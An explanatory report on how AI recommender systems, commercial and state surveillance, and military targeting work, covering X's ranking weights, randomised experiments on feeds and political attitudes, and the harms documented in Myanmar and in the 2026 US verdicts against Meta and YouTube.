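# AI in surveillance, persuasion and military targeting: how the harms arise and how they may grow

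## What platforms and security agencies have in common

Artificial intelligence (AI) chooses much of what people see online, mostly through recommender systems, which select and order content for each user. AI also increasingly helps police, border officials, intelligence services and armed forces decide whom to look at. These state systems search phone records, camera footage, travel data or social media posts and flag people for questioning, for a watchlist (a list of people whom officials stop or monitor) or, in war, for attack. Persuasion is both commercial and political, since advertisers, political campaigns and governments all use data about people to decide what to tell them.

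Platforms and security agencies have different purposes and answer to different laws, but they follow the same four steps. They collect data about people. They predict something about each person, such as which video the person will watch next or whether the person belongs to an armed group. They act on the prediction, by playing a video or opening a file. Then they record what happened, which can serve as data for the next round.

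States gathered information on their populations long before electronics, as Rob Lucas notes in *The Surveillance Business*, an essay in New Left Review. Punch cards automated work that clerks already did. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, let organisations do this work for far more people and with messier material, such as video and free text.

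### A video feed and a target list

On a short-video service the next video starts by itself, so a click no longer shows interest. Services therefore rely on watch time, which they log for nearly every video they show, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond a Scalar*. TikTok's one-page user guide, *Control your scroll*, also lists likes, comments, shares, follows, searches and whether a person finished the video as signals.

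Watch time in seconds is ambiguous, because ten seconds is nearly the whole of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. Liu and colleagues therefore divide watch time by the video's length and sort the result into four outcomes: an early exit (below 30 per cent), a middle range, completion (90 to 110 per cent) and "overplay" (above 110 per cent). Their model estimates the probability of each outcome before the person sees the video. *RECAP* (2026) describes a production system that uses a cruder rule. It counts a view as effective if the view lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end, and as a negative response otherwise.

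Predictions also draw on other people's behaviour. TikTok explains in its introduction to its recommender system that if you and another user have engaged with the same two videos, the software may predict that you will engage with a third video that user liked. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Facebook's systems estimate, among other things, how likely you are to comment on a post and how likely your friends are to comment if you share it. A formula uses such estimates to rank content, and the service shows the items ranked highest.

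Platforms record users' responses almost at once. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, which created TikTok, built to do this. One stream of data carries users' actions and another carries the information the system used to make each recommendation. A program joins the two into training examples, the model learns from them, and the training computers send the changed parts of the model to the live service every few minutes. Some results come late, because a person may take days to buy something she saw in the feed, so the system stores the original information until it receives a record of the purchase.

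A target list is a file of people, buildings or vehicles that a military force considers attacking. To compile it, analysts collect intercepted calls, phone locations, drone video and informants' reports about people who never agreed to be monitored. Software then estimates, for instance, that one phone's movements and contacts resemble those of phones that known fighters carried. An officer reviews the proposed target, and a commander approves or rejects a strike.

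The resemblance to the feed ends at the fourth step. A drone films the explosion and analysts assess the damage. The footage can show that the building fell, but it seldom shows whether the man inside belonged to the armed group. Unless someone investigates, the strike may stay in the database as a success, and anyone who later tunes the software on past strikes will treat it as a correct example.

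Watchlists have a less obvious version of the same problem. If an agency monitors a man for five years and he attacks nobody, it can't tell from that whether he was harmless all along or the monitoring deterred him.

### Who pays, and who bears the errors

Most large platforms operate in an attention market, where a service earns money, mostly from advertisers, through its users' time and activity. When Lucas wrote, advertising supplied almost all of Google's and Facebook's revenue. Engagement, the recorded activity of users such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time, therefore matters to a company because it provides both an audience for advertisers and training data for the model.

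Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built revenue directly into the training of an advertising system. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which picks which live sales broadcasts to advertise to each viewer. It learns from past cases, each weighted by the product of three numbers. These reflect how far the viewer went, from entering the broadcast to placing an order; the viewer's long-term value to advertisers; and what the advertisement earns per thousand showings. The model therefore learns most from lucrative viewers who buy. In live use, the system raised revenue by 16.1 per cent over the one it replaced. None of the three numbers measures whether buyers were later satisfied with their purchases. Some companies, such as Meta, do collect similar information. Meta surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to make further predictions.

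Security agencies are funded by taxpayers rather than advertisers, and ministers, legislators and commanders judge them largely on the threats they find and how fast they find them. A missed attack leads to an inquiry, but listing an innocent person usually has no consequences for the agency, because neither the public nor the person may know. In war a target can move within minutes, so commanders have reason to value speed over checking a target again. These pressures encourage agencies to collect more data and flag more potential threats. Courts, the laws of war and analysts' limited hours help limit this, as does the time agencies waste on false leads.

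When a feed recommends the wrong video, the viewer loses a few seconds and swipes on. The company loses a little advertising time and logs the swipe as a correction. This works only for what the company measures. A video that keeps someone watching until three in the morning and leaves her miserable looks like a good recommendation in the log. The measurements are also rougher than they seem. Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data whether a viewer chose to replay a video or the phone looped it automatically.

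When an agency wrongly flags someone, that person can lose a visa, their liberty or their life, and a strike can also harm relatives and neighbours. The agency may face no consequences and may never find out about the mistake.

### Where the concern comes from

Critics of the companies drew attention to this process before critics of the military did. Shoshana Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) summarises the best-known account. She writes that Google at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, when investors were pressing for income, it began using the same records to make advertisements more relevant. Zuboff calls the data from users that a service doesn't need for its own improvement "behavioural surplus". Companies use this data to make forecasts, which she calls "prediction products",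 and sell them to advertisers. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

In her account, competition then forces companies to collect more data, then more varied and intimate data, and finally to steer behaviour, because a company can most reliably predict behaviour it has caused. This last claim causes most of the alarm, but her evidence for it is uneven. Some of it comes from engineers and data scientists describing their own products, and people who sell influence have a reason to overstate how well it works.

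Later work added AI to the argument, as both a consumer of data and a way to exploit it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, calls the result a "surveillance ratchet" in *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, a 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. To infer something about one person, a company needs data on her and on many others. It can then sell that data to buyers who want to infer something else. Hartzog and Richards, in *Big tech is hungry for consumer data. Mass. needs privacy legislation now*, likewise argue that the race to build AI has increased the industry's demand for personal information.

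AI benefits states because it can read far more than any staff could. Venkatasubramanian's example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme, reported by Axios in March 2025, to review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders with AI and look for alleged sympathy with terrorism. The visa holders had written those posts for friends and followers. He adds that a prediction about a person, whether made for a feed or an agency, describes how similar people behave on average. That is good enough for advertising, but it is a poor substitute for evidence of what someone facing deportation did or meant.

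Solove (2026) argues in *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* that thousands of companies hold dossiers which governments can readily obtain, and that government and commercial surveillance are "two sides of the same coin". A law that restrains only one would therefore fail. Zuboff (2022) warns in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* that democratic and illiberal governments alike have come to depend on the platforms for data and prediction, and that state and corporate power may fuse. She also holds that only democratic states are strong enough to stop the companies, so her solution relies on the same governments she fears may join them.

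### The objection that the institutions are too unlike

Several critics think that this way of talking lumps together different kinds of things. Lucas asks why it should matter much that Facebook shows him creepy advertisements, if that is all it does with its data. He is formally free to walk away from a company in a market, and he thinks the real danger begins where that freedom ends. He faults Zuboff for saying so little about the state's active part in building surveillance technology. He also doubts that companies want total prediction. Consumers have limited money, so if one advertiser could guarantee a sale, they would have less to spend on other advertisers' products. Companies need only predict well enough to keep many advertisers paying.

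*Surveillance capitalism and the surveillance state* (2024), an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, uses economics to distinguish commercial from state surveillance. Targeted advertising can save buyers the trouble of searching, and a user who dislikes tracking can install a blocker or change services, but citizens cannot switch to a rival intelligence agency. The agency also works in secret, and the government behind it can compel and punish people.

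Zuboff herself accepts part of this. In 2019 she rejected the comparison of platforms with totalitarian states, arguing that such states worked through violence, while the companies work by modifying behaviour and have no interest in killing anyone. She concedes less about the freedom to leave, and argued in 2022 that nearly every route to economic, political and social life now runs through the platforms.

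Sources disagree about whether technology companies or intelligence agencies face weaker restraints. In her introduction to *Hidden Stratagem* (2023), a graphic novel from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Major Jessica Dawson writes that intelligence agencies face significant oversight in their use of data while technology companies face hardly any. She worries that hostile states can use commercial data to find and pressure American soldiers. The 2024 article, by contrast, describes legislative oversight of the agencies as weak.

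The objection defeats any claim that a platform's feed and a military strike are morally alike, or that one remedy would suit both. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that they share methods and data, as the 2024 article concedes. Once an agency takes a company's records, data that people gave up as consumers becomes a tool of a state power they cannot opt out of. The US National Security Agency took such records from at least nine technology firms under its PRISM programme.

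### How to read the numbers

Readers of research on these systems most often go wrong by confusing per cent with percentage points. Ye and colleagues report that their system raised the rate at which viewers entered live broadcasts by 8.5 per cent. Company papers usually state such gains relative to the old rate. On that reading, if 2 viewers in 100 entered before, 2.17 in 100 enter now, a gain of 0.17 percentage points.

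Studies of attitudes often measure the size of a change against the normal spread of answers, using standard deviations (SD). If people rate a political party from 0 to 100 and their answers have an SD of 20 points, a treatment that raises the average by 4 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the exact middle of the group to above about 58 per cent of it. Readers can use this measure to compare studies that used different scales, but it does not show whether 4 points would change anyone's vote.

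In randomised assignment, chance decides who gets which version of something. Because chance spreads age, politics and temperament evenly across large groups, a later difference between the groups most likely comes from the version they received. Platforms routinely run such trials, called A/B tests, and Liu, Zou and colleagues tested Monolith this way on live traffic. A trial of a few weeks can still miss slow effects, as well as what would happen if everyone received the new version and publishers or politicians adapted to it.

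A false positive is a person or object that a system flags by mistake, such as a farmer whom software marks as a fighter. Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which to act. A lower threshold catches more real fighters but also flags more farmers. The meaning of an error rate also depends on what it is a share of. If what the software searches for is rare, most of its flags can be wrong even when it flags only a tiny fraction of harmless people.

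These research tools work far better for studying platforms than for studying security agencies. Researchers can randomise what people see in a feed and measure the effect to a fraction of a point. Armies don't randomise strikes, so knowledge of military and intelligence systems comes mainly from official documents, leaks, testimony and investigations after the fact. These sources can establish that a particular error happened, but they rarely show how often such errors occur.

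## How engagement ranking works and what it does to political views

The formula that turns predictions about a user into an order of posts is a sum. The software multiplies the estimated probability of each action, such as a like, a reply or a share, by a weight, a number that the company chooses, and adds up the results to give the post's score:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + (weight of a share × probability of a share) + …

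Suppose a ranking system gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 15 and a share 5, and has to rank two posts about the same tax proposal. For a post that explains the proposal calmly, the model gives a certain user a 10 per cent chance of liking it, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 1 per cent chance of sharing, so the post scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. The other post calls the proposal's supporters thieves. The model gives the same user a 4 per cent chance of liking that one, but a 5 per cent chance of replying and a 3 per cent chance of sharing. It scores 0.04 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.94 and appears well above the calm post.

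If equal numbers of such users saw both posts, the calm one would get two and a half times as many likes. The calm post scores lower because replies supply four-fifths of the angry post's score, and the formula counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. With all three weights set to 1, the posts would tie at 0.12, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of weights, even though none of them refers to anger or politics.

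### The weights at Facebook and X

Facebook made a choice of this kind in 2018 with a News Feed change called "Meaningful Social Interactions". The change gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). Interactions with strangers, with small pages and in groups of non-friends counted for less.

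X, then called Twitter, published its code in March 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to ernests's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. A reply that drew a response from the post's author had a weight of 75, and a report to the moderators had about −369, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, instead gives a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, which would make its weight 27 rather than 13.5. The NYU researchers also noted that the release lacked key parameters and the underlying data.

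In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the current code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A release in May contained the formula without its weights. X added the working weights on 13 August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian technology site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned analysis whose author read the code with the help of AI, explains how the weights work.

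| Predicted behaviour | Weight, March 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Each second of viewing | apparently none | 0.004 |

The model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, forty times that of a like. Large weights partly compensate for rarity, since a rare action would otherwise hardly affect the total.

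The formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not a count of reports. Some readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The probability of a report is usually tiny. A chance of 1 in 10,000 takes 0.023 off the score, slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of a like adds.

With the August weights for likes and replies alone, the angry post in the example still scores higher than the calm one, at 0.27 to 0.10. But if the model also predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance that this user will report the angry post, its score falls to 0.036, below the calm post's. This type of formula therefore favours provocative posts only if the people they provoke mostly reply and seldom report them.

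X then multiplies the sum by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and later ones keep less. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, confirms the general rule: a model derived from Grok, xAI's chatbot, predicts engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of the predictions. Outsiders can even run the ranker themselves, as Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch in an interview that Slashdot quoted. X is also introducing a page in its settings where some users can see whether the ranking systems have affected their account or posts.

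Outsiders can use this material to check how X uses predictions to rank posts. The weights alone don't show which posts the model expects conservatives or liberals to reply to, let alone how those posts affect anyone's opinions. Platforms also change the weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, so they go out of date.

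### Why people engage with posts they do not want

People often reply to a post because it annoyed them, so a system that learns from replies and shares can count an upsetting post as a success. Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. According to the summary of that audit in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets that the algorithm recommended.

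Stray and colleagues also review research that found that sensational, moralising and "toxic" posts attract more engagement, as do posts hostile to the other political side. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a shocking event may produce both the hostile posts and the activity around them. However, a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues supports a causal link for toxic posts.

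Viewing time is an even poorer guide to what people want, because they can generate it without deciding anything. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute praised Twitter for apparently leaving viewing time out of its formula, reasoning that people stare at trashy posts they would never choose to share. X has since added it. Based on the weights alone, ten predicted seconds of viewing add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. The institute also praised the heavy weight on negative feedback, which lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

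Engagement also depends on where the software has already placed a post. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three to read more about. The researchers rotated the same posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to sixth to tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40 per cent. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and they didn't rate a post as more relevant, trustworthy or well made when it appeared higher. So some of what a platform records as interest in a post results from the platform's own earlier ranking.

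### How ranking and user behaviour feed each other

If readers click more on items ranked higher, and clicks raise an item's rank, small differences between groups of readers can grow. D'Ignazi and colleagues built a mathematical model of this feedback loop, measured readers' habits to set its parameters, and ran the loop with live participants.

In their model, each reader and each news article has a place on a five-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. Readers arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of ten articles, click on one and then decide whether to like or share it. A click adds one point to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus. A second setting controls personalisation. At zero, everyone sees the same list. At its maximum, the left, centre and right each have a separate list that only their own clicks affect, though moderate and extreme readers on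 the same side still see the same list.

The researchers first measured how 432 Americans behaved with lists in random order. They found three habits:

- An article was 1.09 times as likely to get a click as the one directly below it, other things being equal. Over ten places this compounds, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one.
- Readers preferred articles that matched their own position. Those at the extremes clicked on such articles about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and those in the centre about twice as often.
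- Readers at the extremes were more active. About 50 per cent of the extreme left and 47 per cent of the extreme right said they would like or share the article they had clicked on, against 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else.

The third habit gives readers at the extremes extra influence. Suppose the bonus for a like or share is 100 points. Readers on the extreme left like or share 50 per cent of the time, so their average click adds 1 + 0.50 × 100 = 51 points. The average click by a moderate who likes or shares 35 per cent of the time adds 36. The articles that more extreme readers choose therefore rise up the list, where moderates on the same side see them, and some click on them because they are near the top.

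In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, and the lists changed as participants clicked. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone, while others had full personalisation and the 100-point bonus. In the click-only lists, centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 and extreme-right articles 7.7. With personalisation and the bonus, right-leaning participants saw extreme-right articles at an average rank of 3.2 and centrist ones at 5.5. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less on centrist articles. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly.

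The settings for personalisation and the bonus were deliberately severe, and the live experiment changed both at once. Only the simulations separated their effects, and in those, personalisation drove left and right apart more than the bonus did. The researchers ran three lists for each combination of topic and rule, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. Participants chose among ten articles on a single event and said what they would do on social media, which may differ from what they do on their phones. The experiment measured what people read, so it can't show whether their opinions changed.

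### Switching the algorithm off, and on

In the best-known attempt to measure how feeds affect political opinions, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, in which the newest posts come first. People saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Researchers also detected no effect on attitudes in related experiments that reduced reshared posts, demoted sources that shared the user's politics or removed political advertisements.

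These studies all took away something that users already had. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, by giving a ranked feed to some people who had been using a chronological one. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they had been using, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. They paid participants a few dollars to stay on that feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

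Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed. Chance left 626 of them on it and moved 580 to the algorithm. Compared with those who stayed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (about 25 per cent against 20);
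- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. People who switched to the algorithm also used X more.

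The other 3,759 participants had started on the algorithmic feed. Those the researchers moved to the chronological feed ended up within 0.02 SD of those who stayed, a difference that chance could easily produce. This part of the experiment was three times as large as the other, so it would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 SD back towards liberal positions.

Neither switch changed the party people identified with or their level of affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

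The positive result therefore rests on the roughly 1,200 people who had turned the algorithm off before the study began. They were unusual, because the ranked feed was the default and only 24 per cent of participants had switched it off. They were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but reweighting cannot rule out differences in temperament, such as a stronger wish for control. Splitting the sample by party suggests that Republicans and independents shifted while Democrats hardly moved. The sample is too small to establish this.

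The result also comes from one platform during one summer. The experiment took place after Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. The ranking's conservative tilt may predate his ownership, since an earlier study by Huszár and colleagues found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content.

### Why switching off need not undo switching on

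Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm raised their share by only about one percentage point. The algorithm changed the mix of sources more than the political balance. It cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent and raised the share from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

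People then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. Switching also increased follows of activist accounts, but only conservative ones.

Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed as well. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm with those of people who had not. The first group's feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts, a difference of 9 percentage points. If these people had gone back to the chronological feed, the algorithm would still have partly influenced what they saw.

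The null result at Meta fits this account. If Facebook users had built up their lists of friends, pages and groups over years of ranked feeds, a chronological feed would reorder posts from those same sources and leave most of the earlier influence in place. Experiments in which people left Facebook give some support, because leaving also stops them seeing posts from those sources. Leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 trial. In a 2020 trial, it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

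A common defence of the platforms is that users' own choices do more than the ranking to limit their exposure to opposing views, as earlier research on Facebook found. But if the ranking influences whom people choose to follow, some of what looks like free choice is a delayed effect of the ranking.

Even so, the explanation is less certain than the effect. Nobody randomised which accounts people followed, so the new accounts may have changed people's opinions or may have appealed to people whose opinions were already changing. The data on followed accounts for people who began on the chronological feed cover only 556 users. Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may also have had no political effect to undo, because the two platforms differ in their users, their owners and the amount of politics they carry. Switching on a ranked feed for Facebook users who had never had one would help settle this,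 and Gauthier and colleagues call for such tests on other platforms.

### Changing what the ranking favours

Switching people to a chronological feed changes the sources, popularity and subject matter of posts all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused any effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of only one type of content in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days, their browser extension moved posts up or down people's X feeds if the posts expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Moving these posts up increased affective polarisation, and moving them down reduced it.

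Stray and colleagues report that the reduction was equivalent to 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect in their experiment. The two results are compatible because X's algorithm added entertainment as well as posts from activists, and nobody selected the posts in either feed for their hostility.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such a change lasts and whether it works elsewhere. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking methods that might improve relations between political camps. They chose three entries, added two methods of their own and tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. Their browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items in a feed and sent them to the researchers' server,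 which reordered, removed or added posts before the user saw them. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 participants to one of the five methods or to the platforms' normal ranking.

One method moved posts up the feed if a language model had classified them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. Another did the same and also moved down posts containing insults, attacks on people's identity or moral outrage. A third showed people posts that defied stereotypes, such as one in which a liberal figure took a typically conservative position. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The last added articles from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the feed.

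Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change would offset roughly two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Only two methods had a significant effect individually. Raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD.

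The effect is very small, and the statistical evidence for it is moderate. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly: polarisation, time on the platforms and users' experiences. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change. The final survey had only 3,739 responses. But the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction, and the extension could not alter feeds in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling. The effect might therefore be larger if a platform applied such a ranking everywhere.

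Healthier feeds did not always reduce the time people spent on a platform. On average, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The method that sought posts with appeal to both parties was an exception and reduced time on X. These average changes were about 20 seconds a day on desktop computers, so little can be inferred from them about revenue. But the increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not maximizing the time these users spent there.

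However, users reported worse experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, by 0.038 SD, mainly under the methods that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why. Bad news may have upset people, or the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. Raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five methods.

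These experiments, like others on a fraction of users, do not show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect the benefit would grow, because users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts and people who write for an audience would adapt to the new ranking, but their design could not measure either response. Estimates of harm have the same limitation, because when an experiment turns off the algorithm for one person, that person still reads what others write to suit it.

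## Documented harms from feeds

The most serious accusations about feeds are that they contributed to ethnic violence in Myanmar and harmed children's mental health. Much of the evidence comes from human rights investigators, courts and regulators, who examine whether a company behaved badly or contributed to a harm. They seldom estimate how much less harm a different feed would have done.

### Facebook in Myanmar

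In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. The mission wrote that Facebook was the internet for most users in the country, and that it was a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate. It called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not measure how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

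In 2018 the consultancy BSR published *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar*, a review Facebook had commissioned. BSR concluded that people had used the platform to incite offline violence, and Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this. BSR's advice dealt largely with content rules and their enforcement, which had been limited. Steve Stecklow found in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problematic posts for Facebook in early 2015.

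These findings mainly concern what Facebook left on its service. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Meta's ranking had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the atrocities. Amnesty interviewed refugees and used internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed. One document concerned a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim speeches. More than 70 per cent of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook's software queues a video to follow one the user chose.

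The document is direct evidence that recommendations brought one piece of propaganda most of its audience, but it dates from 2020, three years after the massacres. Most of the other internal evidence Amnesty cites on ranking is about other countries or the platform as a whole. The 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and shares cannot explain violence that began in 2017, although Facebook already ranked posts by predicted engagement before then.

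Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times in 2018 that hundreds of Myanmar military personnel ran covert pages about pop stars and national heroes and used them to spread anti-Rohingya material. When Facebook removed military-linked pages and accounts that August, they had almost 12 million followers. A chronological feed would also have delivered their posts to those followers. There is therefore a strong case that Facebook hosted incitement and reacted too slowly. Ranking plausibly made matters worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

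The best statistical evidence on such violence comes from Germany. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when anti-refugee posts became more common on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the platform. The link largely disappeared during local internet outages. This suggests that access to Facebook can contribute to violence, but an outage cuts off both the posts and the ranking, so the finding can't separate their effects.

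### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to go to trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that she became addicted, which worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Jurors were told to ignore the content she saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects companies from liability for what users post. The verdict therefore concerns features that keep content coming, and provides little evidence about which posts the software chose.

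Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal documents. According to the Associated Press's report of his opening statement, a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and the staff to pushers, and Google documents likened some of the company's products to a casino. Lanier also cited Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said it found that children who had lived through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction and that parental controls made little difference. Documents like these help show what a company knew, but they are much weaker evidence of how many children its products harmed.

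Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had spent about one minute a day on average watching Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff, one more than she needed. They assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. The $6 million award consists of $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta owes $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In June the judge denied a new trial and, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July,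 according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

K.G.M. had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media caused them. A jury can find this even if something else did as much damage. The finding also can't be used to estimate how social media affects other children. Suppose an app seriously harms 2 teenagers in every 100, helps 2 others equally and makes no difference to the rest. Its average effect is zero, yet both of the harmed teenagers could deserve to win in court. A correct verdict for one of them would be just as compatible with an app that harms 20 in 100. People who sue are also not a random sample of users.

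### New Mexico and the settlements

In the same week, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken state law. The state had accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and of hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. The jury counted thousands of violations, each of which added to the total penalty of $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The total therefore reflects the number of violations rather than the amount of damage to children.

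In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required warnings on the platforms. Meta disputes the verdict. A $25 billion order against the company in October came from a different New Mexico case, about misleading users about data privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

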